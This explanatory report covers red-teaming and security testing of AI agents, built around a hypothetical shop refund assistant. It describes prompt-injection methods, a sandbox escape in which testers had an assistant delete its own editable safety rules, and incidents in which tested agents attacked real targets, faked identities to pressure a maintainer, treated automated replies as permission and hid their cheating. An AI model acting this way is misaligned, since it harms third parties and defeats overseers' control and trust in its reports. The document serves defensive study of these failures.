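# Red-teaming and security reviews of AI agents, and the limits of finding failures after the fact

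## AI agents, security testing and what assurance means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write software, search internal records, answer customers and handle payments. An agent acts with permissions its operator has given it, so its errors can leak data or move money, whereas a chatbot's error might only produce incorrect text.

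Companies that run AI agents tend to justify trust in them by attacking them in tests before launch (a practice called red-teaming), letting outsiders examine them, and disclosing and repairing failures when they occur. Each practice finds failures, but it is harder to tell how much any of them proves about failures nobody has found yet. That depends on how the agent works, which failure is being considered, and the kind of test used.

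### How an agent works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can use tools and interact with its environment, for instance by creating files or acting on the web, in pursuit of goals and with little or no human oversight. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools.

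In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs an assistant that reads customers' email, looks up their records and issues refunds. The assistant uses a language model that the shop rents from an AI developer. The model itself only produces text. The scaffolding, which is the software around the model, gives it a list of tools (read the mailbox, look up an order, issue a refund, send a reply). When the model's output contains a request for one of these tools, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. Each tool comes with a credential, a secret key that the mailbox, order database or payment service checks before it responds. The assistant also has a memory, a file of notes on earlier cases, which the scaffolding adds to the model's input when the same customer writes again.

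A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The scaffolding passes her email to the model together with the shop's standing instructions. The model first outputs a request to look up the order, and the database returns the price, $40, and the card she paid with. The model then outputs a request to refund $40 to that card, followed by a short apology, which the scaffolding sends. Nobody at the shop has read any of this. The standing instructions limit refunds to the price paid and to the card used for the purchase, and require the model to refer anything above $200 to a member of staff. The shop has an important choice about whether to enforce these limits with anything other than the written instructions.

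The rented model is only one part of what can fail. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish the model from the agent (the model with its memory, tools and controlling loop) and both from the deployed system, which also includes the people and other agents around it. The model's developer may have tested it thoroughly without ever seeing the shop's refund tool. Many practical failures come from the set-up around the model, according to *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026): permissions expire, tools change their format, stored information goes stale and nobody is sure who owns the agent. The researchers based this judgement on scenarios they devised themselves, and left checking it against independently reported failures to later work.

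### What can go wrong, and from where

Security engineers classify damage to information as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a US government standard, defines confidentiality as preserving authorized restrictions on who may see information, and integrity as guarding it against improper modification or destruction. *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, from InterPARES Trust's terminology database, quotes the standard's definition of a loss of availability as "the disruption of access to or use of information or an information system."

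The refund assistant could fail under any of the three:

- Confidentiality: it answers one customer with another customer's home address and order history.
- Integrity: it marks an unreturned item as returned and pays out money that the shop does not owe.
- Availability: it gets into a loop, looking up the same order thousands of times, until the order database stops responding to anyone.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes close technical counterparts, such as leaks through an agent's memory, false information planted in that memory, and endless loops that exhaust a service. The researchers work for NVIDIA and Lakera, an AI security company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but the examples are uncontroversial.

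Only the loop would interrupt anyone's work, and staff would notice a database outage within minutes. But the assistant could include the stranger's address in an otherwise correct and courteous reply, then move on to the next email as usual. A failure like this, in which the service keeps working normally, is a silent failure. Deleting data falls between the categories because it damages integrity and also leaves users without something they expected to find.

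These harms have two separate sources, and a test aimed at one can miss the other. The first is an outsider who manipulates the agent, usually through prompt injection. The outsider places text in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. A fraudster could write to the shop about a late parcel and add, in white letters on a white background, an order to refund $190 to his own card. This works because the scaffolding puts the email into the same input as the shop's instructions. The fraudster cannot access the payment service himself, so he uses the assistant's access. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent that fails this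 way. An attacker gains control of a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's excessive privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Because every action runs under the trusted agent's identity, the logs look legitimate, which delays discovery.

Attacks can also come by routes other than the mailbox. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker reaches an agent that handles customer support tickets through a third-party scheduling component that the organisation never reviewed properly. The agent keeps relying on permission checks it made at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. NIST adds the risk of backdoors, which someone deliberately places in a model.

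In the other kind of failure, an agent exceeds its authority while pursuing its assigned task, with no attacker involved. NIST's request for information also covers this risk, noting that an uncompromised model may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. One example is specification gaming, in which an agent meets its stated goal in a way its designers did not want. The cyber agencies describe an agent that is given the goal of maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. Similarly, the shop might score its assistant on how many complaints it closes. If a $600 refund is waiting in a queue for staff approval, the assistant might issue three $200 refunds instead and close the case. All the emails involved are honest, so a filter for hostile text would find nothing to remove. OpenAI's agents were also working on an assigned task,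 a cybersecurity evaluation, when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Six kinds of test and review

Most of the methods for looking for such failures come from existing security practice. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who answered NIST that agents bring new threats, and that established security principles are still relevant but need adapting. The vocabulary also comes from security practice, and companies use it loosely. A statement that experts have "tested" an agent could refer to any of the following except perhaps the last.

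| Practice | Who does it | When | Access | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Model developers, researchers | Before release, and again for each new version | A model or agent, and a fixed set of tasks | This version reached this score on these tasks |
| Red-teaming exercise | People assigned to act as attackers, from inside or outside | Mostly before launch and after large changes | What a real attacker would have, sometimes more | These attacks work; these people did not find others |
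| Penetration test | Authorized security testers | Over an agreed period, often repeated | Named systems, within agreed limits; sometimes design documents and code | Testers could, or could not, get past these defences |
| Security review | Security engineers, from inside or outside | At design time and before changes | Design, code, permissions and operating practice | This design allows, or blocks, these actions |
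| Audit | Internal or independent auditors | At set intervals, or when a rule requires it | Policies, records, staff | The organisation did, or did not, follow this standard |
| Incident investigation | The operator, hired specialists or an authority | After a suspected failure | Logs, transcripts, affected systems | This is what happened, as far as the surviving records go |

A benchmark is the easiest kind of test to repeat and compare, but it can mislead about security. If the shop runs its assistant on 500 sample complaints and it handles 99% correctly, the five failures might be harmless slips of tone or payments to strangers. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, warns that an aggregate accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors.

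"Red-teaming" has two meanings, so it matters which one a company has in mind when it cites the term. In ordinary cybersecurity, it means a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes (NIST, *red team exercise*). Testers may email or telephone staff, or look over their shoulders, according to ATO Pathways' *ca 8.2*, a copy of a NIST control text. In AI, the term often has a narrower meaning, the search for inputs that make a model behave badly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise in 2024 that enrolled 457 people, who tried, among other things, to get harmful food advice from a meal planner and spoilers from a film guide. The targets were language models in test scenarios, not connected to a shop's payment service. Kennedy and colleagues write that AI red-teaming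 aims at "coverage", a comprehensive view of the ways a system can do harm, but lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red-teaming empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities but adds that red teams sometimes miss them.

A penetration test is more clearly defined. Under the most common definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. One variant gives them all available documentation, including source code. For the refund assistant, testers might try to steal the payment credential from the server where the scaffolding runs, without sending the model any emails.

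For either exercise, the shop would probably want a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. It would hold a copy of the assistant, made-up customers and a payment service that moves no money. The cyber agencies recommend testing in sandboxes before an agent goes into use. However, *AI-GRACE* requires tests to exercise the actual integration path, and an imitation payment service may accept requests that the real one would refuse, or the reverse.

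A security reviewer can find weaknesses without attacking the system. For example, a reviewer could read the settings of the shop's payment credential and see that it permits refunds to any card in the world, which a thousand test emails might never have revealed. An auditor checks whether the shop followed its own rules. Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), in a NIST guide to technical security testing, treat finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance as distinct purposes for the same techniques. The shop could comply with its policy and still be vulnerable if it checked the assistant's permissions every quarter, as required, but left them too broad each time. An investigator works backwards from a particular failure and can trace only what the logs recorded. The cyber agencies warn that when several agents are involved, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning can make it hard to tell which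 component caused an error.

### What assurance means

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system will not fail in stated ways. NIST similarly defines it as good reasons for believing that a system meets, or will meet, a particular claim about its security or its handling of private data. Some claims are much broader than others. Under NIST's *System Assurance*, the claim is that the system functions as intended and is "free of exploitable vulnerabilities", no matter who introduced them or at what stage. No test could establish that for the refund assistant, because the testers would have to try every email anyone might send. Testing is more likely to establish a claim that names one failure in one setting.

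In *AI-GRACE*, an assurance requirement has to state the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population and workload, the version, and the treatment of uncertainty. For the shop, the claim might be that version 3 of the assistant sends refunds only to the card used for the purchase, whatever a customer's email contains. Testers who know the standing instructions would write 2,000 hostile emails in English and submit each one ten times, because the model's output varies from run to run. One refund to a wrong card would count as failure.

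If the assistant passes, the shop has a clean result, meaning that no one observed a failure during the test. It can report that these testers, with this much effort, found no way to make version 3 misdirect a refund. It has learned little about how the assistant handles emails in Polish or instructions hidden in an attached photograph, or about how version 4 will behave.

Applying test results to the running service requires a separate argument. Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them, and they find that the argument is the weak part of agent testing. (Bengio and colleagues use the related term "safety case" for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.) From a review of 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions that testers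 make about a system, for example that it behaves repeatably and that evidence about it stays current. Agents weaken all eight. An agent with a memory, for instance, changes from week to week even if nobody modifies it on purpose. Richard and colleagues studied military command systems and reviewed methods instead of running attacks, but the problem with memory also applies to the refund assistant, which has one. They conclude that existing methods cannot support broad claims about a whole system but could support narrower ones if the methods mature.

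*AI Assurance* (2026) states that a passing test suite is evidence of correctness for ordinary software, whereas tests of an AI system can only reduce risk and bound the failures that remain. This overstates what tests show about ordinary software, whose testers also try only a sample of inputs. Engineers were disputing whether testing and patching could ever make a system secure long before AI agents existed.

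Saying that a system cannot do something requires evidence about how it was built, beyond a report that testers tried and found nothing. For example, the shop could issue the assistant a payment credential that works only for refunds to the original card, so that the payment service rejects every other request. This is a designed-in control, a limit enforced by the system's construction (such as a missing permission or a blocked network route) regardless of what the model outputs. The sentence about cards in the standing instructions is not a designed-in control, because it works only if the model follows it. With the restricted credential in place, the claim depends much less on the 2,000 emails. A reviewer would instead examine the payment service's code and settings, and check that the assistant has no other way to reach the money, such as a staff password left in an old order note. If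 both checks hold up, the shop can say that the assistant cannot send refunds to the wrong card. It still cannot rule out an unwarranted refund to the right card, such as $150 for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition.

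## What red-teaming finds in agent systems

### A red-team exercise on the refund assistant

Suppose the shop hires testers to attack its refund assistant before launch. They begin with a threat model, a written statement of who might attack, what they want and what access they already have. The shop settles on two attackers. One is a stranger who knows only the shop's email address and wants money. The other is a real customer who wants either money or somebody else's home address. The shop leaves out dishonest employees, who could issue refunds without the assistant's help. Testers can check a threat model against a public list of common failures. The consulting firm Milliman used a list from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, to organise its account of an exercise on an internally built agent. The security company DeepKeep carried out the attacks and found wide gaps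 in the agent's guardrail (a rule or filter meant to keep a model within limits).

The testers and the shop also have to agree on rules before testing begins. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), an article by ZwillGen, a US law firm that runs such exercises for clients, lists what the rules should cover: test accounts, the data testers may touch, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping, and whom to tell about an urgent finding.

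The testers then list the assistant's tools and, for each one, what its credential permits and who outside the shop can write text that the tool returns to the model.

| Tool | What the credential permits | Outsiders who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Every message | Anyone with an email account |
| Look up an order | Every customer's orders and addresses | Customers, through names and delivery notes |
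| Issue a refund | Any amount, to any card | Nobody |
| Send a reply | Any address | Nobody |
| Case memory | Reading and adding notes | Customers, when the assistant copies from their emails |

ZwillGen frequently finds that an agent can do more than its product team intended, because a convenience such as inspecting files can let the agent run commands when combined with another tool. The last column lists the channels testers can use for attacks. The delivery note is easier to miss than the mailbox because a customer types it at checkout, and the scaffolding adds it to the model's input weeks later, when someone asks about a late parcel.

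The testers now write hostile text for each channel. Some of it imitates a message from the shop's management, some cites a refund policy that does not exist, and some spreads a request over several emails that look harmless one at a time. A good tester checks what the assistant does with each attempt and adjusts the next one. Testers also have to submit every promising attempt many times, because a fraudster can send a thousand emails for free. If an attack works once in fifty tries, a tester who submits it ten times will miss it about four times in five.

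ZwillGen's testers check how an agent behaves when an honest task becomes difficult, which tests with hostile text don't show. They give the agent an objective, leave out some of the steps for reaching it, and add an obstacle. They then watch whether the agent asks for guidance, stops, or treats the obstacle as one more technical problem. At the shop, they could submit a genuine complaint that warrants a $600 refund, leave the request for staff approval unanswered, and see whether the assistant splits the refund into three to avoid needing approval.

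Testers should score the assistant by what it did, and the reliable record of that is the imitation payment service's log. The assistant might tell the fraudster that it cannot refund another card when it has already sent the request, and a tester who read only the replies would record a pass. Some common tools do not capture these actions on their own. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for attacking AI models, tests a model's behaviour but does not itself run agents or call their tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The shop would have to connect PyRIT to the sandboxed assistant and collect the payment records separately.

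For each successful attack, the testers hand over the text they used, the tool calls, the timestamps and the logs, so that others can repeat it. They also classify the fault. ZwillGen separates ordinary software vulnerabilities, unsafe model behaviour, defects in the scaffolding and poor product design, because the repairs differ. A payment credential that accepts any card needs a narrower permission, which the shop can set itself. If the model follows instructions in delivery notes, the shop may need a filter, or a better model from its supplier. An approval screen that shows staff "refund $200" but not the two earlier refunds needs a redesign.

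After the repair, the testers repeat the original attack and try reworded versions of it. They also run a batch of honest complaints, because a filter that rejected every email mentioning a bank card would stop the fraud but also block a good deal of legitimate business. Model developers retest in a similar way. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new automated attacks.

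### What public competitions add

The Agent Red Teaming competition invited the public to attack 22 AI agents in 44 deployment scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that competitors submitted 1.8 million attacks, more than 60,000 of which made an agent violate its policy. The agents ran in environments the organisers had prepared, so the results concern simulated deployments, not any company's live service.

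About one attack in thirty succeeded, but attackers can try repeatedly and share what works. To test how well successful attacks transferred across models, the researchers filtered them with a stricter automated judge and kept at most five for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. They tried the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models, including two that the competitors had never attacked, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Most agents committed nearly all the violations within roughly 10 to 100 attempts per behaviour.

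These attacks had already worked on at least one target, so the result applies to an attacker who starts with proven attacks, and a beginner would need longer. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. The competition is better evidence of how well attacks on one product work on others than of how often a current agent would fail.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections? (2026)* covers a later competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose organisers worked with leading developers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its 41 scenarios involve agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. The researchers were interested in attacks that both succeed and stay hidden from the user, which makes this a closer model of silent failure than earlier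 competitions. Against the refund assistant, such an attack would have to redirect the money and still leave an ordinary-looking reply to the customer.

In Security Arena, which ran in March and April 2026, both the attackers and the defenders were programs. *Adaptive Adversaries (2026)* reports 21 submitted attack programs and 20 submitted defence programs, all using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Contests could last up to ten rounds, so an attacking program could react to a refusal. The organisers withheld 21 scenarios for scoring, so entrants could not tune their programs to the exact cases. More than half of the withheld scenarios involved indirect prompt injection, and six involved leaks of personal or other private data.

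### Failures in the software around the model

These competitions mostly test what a model can be led to do through text. An attacker who takes over a real product may gain far more than one forbidden action. ZwillGen described such a case in an earlier version of its article, which Mondaq republished. The firm's testers used only the chat window available to any customer to attack a consumer assistant for everyday personal and business tasks.

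The assistant would run commands on its own server when a user asked it to. It lacked administrator rights, and some routes to the outside network were closed. The assistant tried one workaround after another, describing each as help with the user's problem, until the testers had a remote terminal with full control of its computing environment. They then found its safety rules in ordinary text files that the assistant's own account could edit, so they removed the rules. The altered assistant scanned its surroundings and wrote a plan for attacking them further. The testers did not carry out that plan, but they used the assistant's email and calendar access to produce a message with hidden instructions, to show how one user's agent might take over another's.

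ZwillGen sells this kind of assessment, and the case is hard to check because the firm did not name the product. The version on the firm's website, updated on 28 August 2026, leaves the case out. Still, the reported cause is specific and plausible: the safety rules were text that the agent could rewrite, and nothing outside the agent enforced them.

A better-documented attack needed faults in both the software and the model. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a released OpenAI product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team found two new security vulnerabilities and at first believed that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances,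 it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. A software tester working alone might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and someone testing only the model would probably not have found them.

An attacker can also bypass the model entirely. In February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, aimed its own AI agent at Lilli, the platform that McKinsey's consultants use to search internal research and discuss client work. According to CodeWall's first-hand account, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no login. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which the platform's software accepts requests, and 22 of them did not require a login.

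One of these endpoints stored users' searches in a database. Its software handled the search terms safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into the database command, so an outsider could insert their own commands. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest kinds of software flaw. CodeWall's agent worked out the command's structure from error messages over fifteen attempts. CodeWall writes that within two hours it could read and change the whole production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages and records of 728,000 files. CodeWall notified McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day.

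McKinsey said an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else unauthorised had accessed client data, according to D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. CodeWall mostly described what an intruder could have reached, so the two accounts only partly overlap. CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, and outsiders cannot confirm the full scale of its claims.

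The flaw had little to do with AI. The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, who attributed the compromise to classic failures of application security. He also pointed out a consequence that older systems did not have. An intruder could have rewritten the database's 95 sets of instructions governing how Lilli's models respond, and employees would have kept using the tool and received altered advice. The refund assistant would be exposed in the same way if the shop kept its standing instructions in a poorly protected database. An intruder could delete the sentence about refund cards without emailing the assistant, and testers who worked only through the mailbox would never find the weakness.

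### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An Australian gym member wanted a place in a class, and their AI assistant pursued that goal using methods the member had not authorised, even though nobody had hijacked it. According to ZwillGen's summary of the news reports, the assistant found a way to book classes beyond the permitted period. It also tried out a cancellation function on another member's hold, which moved its own user up the waiting list by one place.

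AISI has studied this kind of behaviour in laboratory tests. It defines "cheating" as using unintended or unauthorised means to complete a task, and every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A shop that relied on the assistant's own account of how it closed a case could therefore be misled.

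The clearest real-world example came from AISI's own testing. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran seven models 122 times on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, to compare a new range with an existing one and measure what the models could do. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. These conditions differ from those of publicly available products.

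AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

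AISI discovered the activity when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff then searched the transcripts of all the runs for similar behaviour. The test produced valuable evidence about overstepping, but its scoring did not provide the first sign of it, and nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran.

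Agents overstepped in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent oversteps. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages explaining how to use its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI's mistakes also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The instructions did not forbid deceiving people or attacking outside targets. But agents overstepped in some runs where they had the information needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behavior.

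To repeat parts of the incident under controlled conditions, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the transcript. The model began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The replays started partway through a run that had already gone badly, so the 83% figure does not estimate how often the model would attack when starting a fresh task. The results do show that the original attack was not a fluke and that the models differed sharply in the same situation.

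AISI used replays to test whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. The researchers edited the summary of earlier events that they gave the model so that it clearly stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would, and then went ahead. This gives operators little reason to expect that describing the situation more accurately would solve the problem.

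In September 2026, AISI published a separate study that found GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The tests took place before Astra's public release, with its cyber classifiers off, and involved no live systems.

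AISI also tried telling Astra that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The shop's $200 approval rule could fail in the same way if an automatic acknowledgement from the staff queue reached the assistant as text. A payment service that required a signed approval from a named employee would not have this problem.

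AISI's main reservation about the simulation was that Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was artificial and behaved differently as a result. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

### How much depends on the test

There is good evidence that these percentages may reflect the testers and their arrangements as much as the agents. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own tests, but worse in AISI's simulations. Both results could be correct. OpenAI's tests included a simulation based on internal work with Codex, its coding agent, and ordinary programming gives an agent far fewer reasons to attack someone else's software than a hard security challenge does.

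The choice of scenario can greatly change the result of a red-teaming test, even when the model, the attacker program and the defender program stay the same. *Adaptive Adversaries* reports 50 runs of a baseline attacker against a baseline defender in each of the 21 Security Arena scenarios, carried out before the entries were scored. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where it never succeeded. A company could report an excellent or a terrible result depending on which of these scenarios it selected.

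Results also depend on how much access the agent has, and testers sometimes give it more than they intended. In an AISI test reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected servers without doing so. The models' safeguards were off, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. AISI has also found that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured abilities, so a low success rate may mean only that the testers stopped the agent too soon.

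ZwillGen proposes testing the deployed system as a whole, including its scaffolding, tools, permissions and accumulated context. This makes the choice of test conditions less arbitrary. The shop can give its sandboxed assistant the same instructions, filters and kinds of credential as the live one, because those conditions matter to its customers. It might also run the tests with the filters off to learn what the other controls would stop if an attacker got past them. The shop should report the two results separately because they measure different things.

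Repeating a test helps with chance variation, and it is most informative when testers change one thing at a time. AISI altered the part of the summary about the target and saw no fall in attacks, so it could rule out a simple misunderstanding about the target. The shop could compare two versions of the assistant by sending each the same emails the same number of times. If version 3 misdirected sixty refunds in a thousand attempts and version 4 misdirects six, the new version resists those attacks better, though neither figure predicts how much the shop will lose to fraud next year.

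But repeating a set of tests won't reveal an attack that nobody thought to include. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its Astra simulations, and it called detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical problem. Testers' skill is also harder to standardise than the assistant's settings. CAISI's team needed expertise in both software security and agent hijacking to turn two apparently harmless flaws into a working attack on ChatGPT Agent, and a team with only one of those skills might have missed it.

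This dependence on the testers weakens the evidence from a low success rate much more than the evidence from an individual finding. If testers make the deployed assistant send $190 to the wrong card and an engineer can repeat the attack from their notes, the shop has a weakness to repair, however unusual the testers' skills. But if the testers fail, a more capable team might still succeed.

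## What a test without failures proves

Suppose testers send the refund assistant 520 hostile emails and none misdirects a refund. The shop can calculate exactly how often the assistant might still fail, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for AI agents.

### The bound for zero failures

Let p be the chance that a hostile email misdirects a refund. Assume that p is the same for every email and that no result affects another. One email then passes with probability 1 − p, and all n emails pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

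p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

With 520 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in about 174. With 2,100, it is 0.14%, or one in 701. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day and fails at the 0.14% rate would fail about 14 times a day. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30,000 clean trials.

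*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a laboratory study that found no misgrading, the misbehaviour it was checking for, in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the formula above, that model could still misgrade about once in 935 runs.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests, not the chance that this assistant fails less often than the bound. To calculate that chance, the shop would also need to judge how likely each failure rate was before the test.

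### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026) takes that extra step in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from the research unit of the security company APIsec. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and applies it to lists of prompts for testing language models, but it works equally well for an agent's tasks.

Kaur compares two possibilities. In the shop's case, a bad version of the assistant might misdirect a refund in one of every 1,000 hostile emails, and a good version in one of every 2,000. The bad version would pass all 520 trials 59.4% of the time, and the good version 77.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the clean result is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean that the shop had learned nothing from the test. If the shop initially thought the two versions equally likely, the clean result should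 reduce its belief in the bad one from 50% to about 44%.

The same test is much more informative about common failures. The good version fails half as often as the bad one in every row of the table below. The third column applies Kaur's formula to a shop that starts at 50%, and the other results are Kaur's own.

| Bad version fails | Chance that it passes 520 trials | Belief in the bad version after 520 clean trials | Chance that it passes 2,100 trials | Clean trials needed to shift the odds tenfold |
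|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 0.5% | 7% | almost 0% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 44% | 12.2% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 49% | 81.1% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 50% | 97.9% | 460,514 |

The last column comes from solving the likelihood ratio for n. If t is the shop's target ratio (0.1 for a tenfold shift), and p and s are the failure rates of the bad and good versions, the shop needs at least ln(t) / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − s)] clean trials. If the failure becomes ten times rarer, the shop needs about ten times as many trials.

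The ratio the shop should require depends on how bad a mistake would be. If launching a bad version would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the shop starts from even odds, Kaur's rule requires the odds to shift a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean trials for a failure that happens once in 100 trials and 92,097 for one that happens once in 10,000. Kaur concludes that for the rarest failures, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, such as guarantees from how the system was built.

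Kaur also argues that for common failures a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, by a factor of 1.4 at a rate of one in 100. This is correct, but both results favour the good version. A version that fails once in 100 trials would produce about five failures in 520, so seeing only one also suggests that the assistant is the good version. The comparison doesn't weaken the case for repairing a fault that testers have found.

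### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

Kaur's figures so far describe a fixed list of prompts. Skilled testers adjust each attempt to the last response, so a tester who sends the assistant 100 emails this way has run one trial. All 100 emails depend on the same person's ideas. If the tester never thinks to hide instructions in a delivery note, none of the emails tests that route. To run a second trial, the shop has to start again with a team that has not seen the first team's notes.

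One such trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. How much it provides depends on how differently the campaign would turn out against an unsafe system and an acceptable one. Suppose a team would break an unsafe assistant 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A clean result is then nine times as likely from the acceptable assistant, at 90% versus 10%. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, so a factor of nine is 3.17 bits. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 prompts, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence.

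Suppose a second team breaks unsafe assistants 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time. This might happen if the shop gave the testers source code and staff passwords, so that they could break even an assistant that no outside fraudster could. The unsafe assistant survives 10% of campaigns and the acceptable one 15%, so a clean result raises the odds that the assistant is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. Clean results from five independent campaigns raise them by a factor of 7.6, or 2.92 bits, which is less than the first team provided in one campaign. The two teams would look equally good if a company advertised only their 90% success rate against unsafe assistants.

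Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the mathematics and did not measure them. To measure the 90%, the shop could give several teams of testers a copy of the assistant with a known weakness, without telling them about the weakness, and count how many teams find it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models suitable for such a check but almost never report the resulting rate. The other rate is harder to measure because the shop would need an assistant it already knew was acceptable.

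### When the assumptions fail

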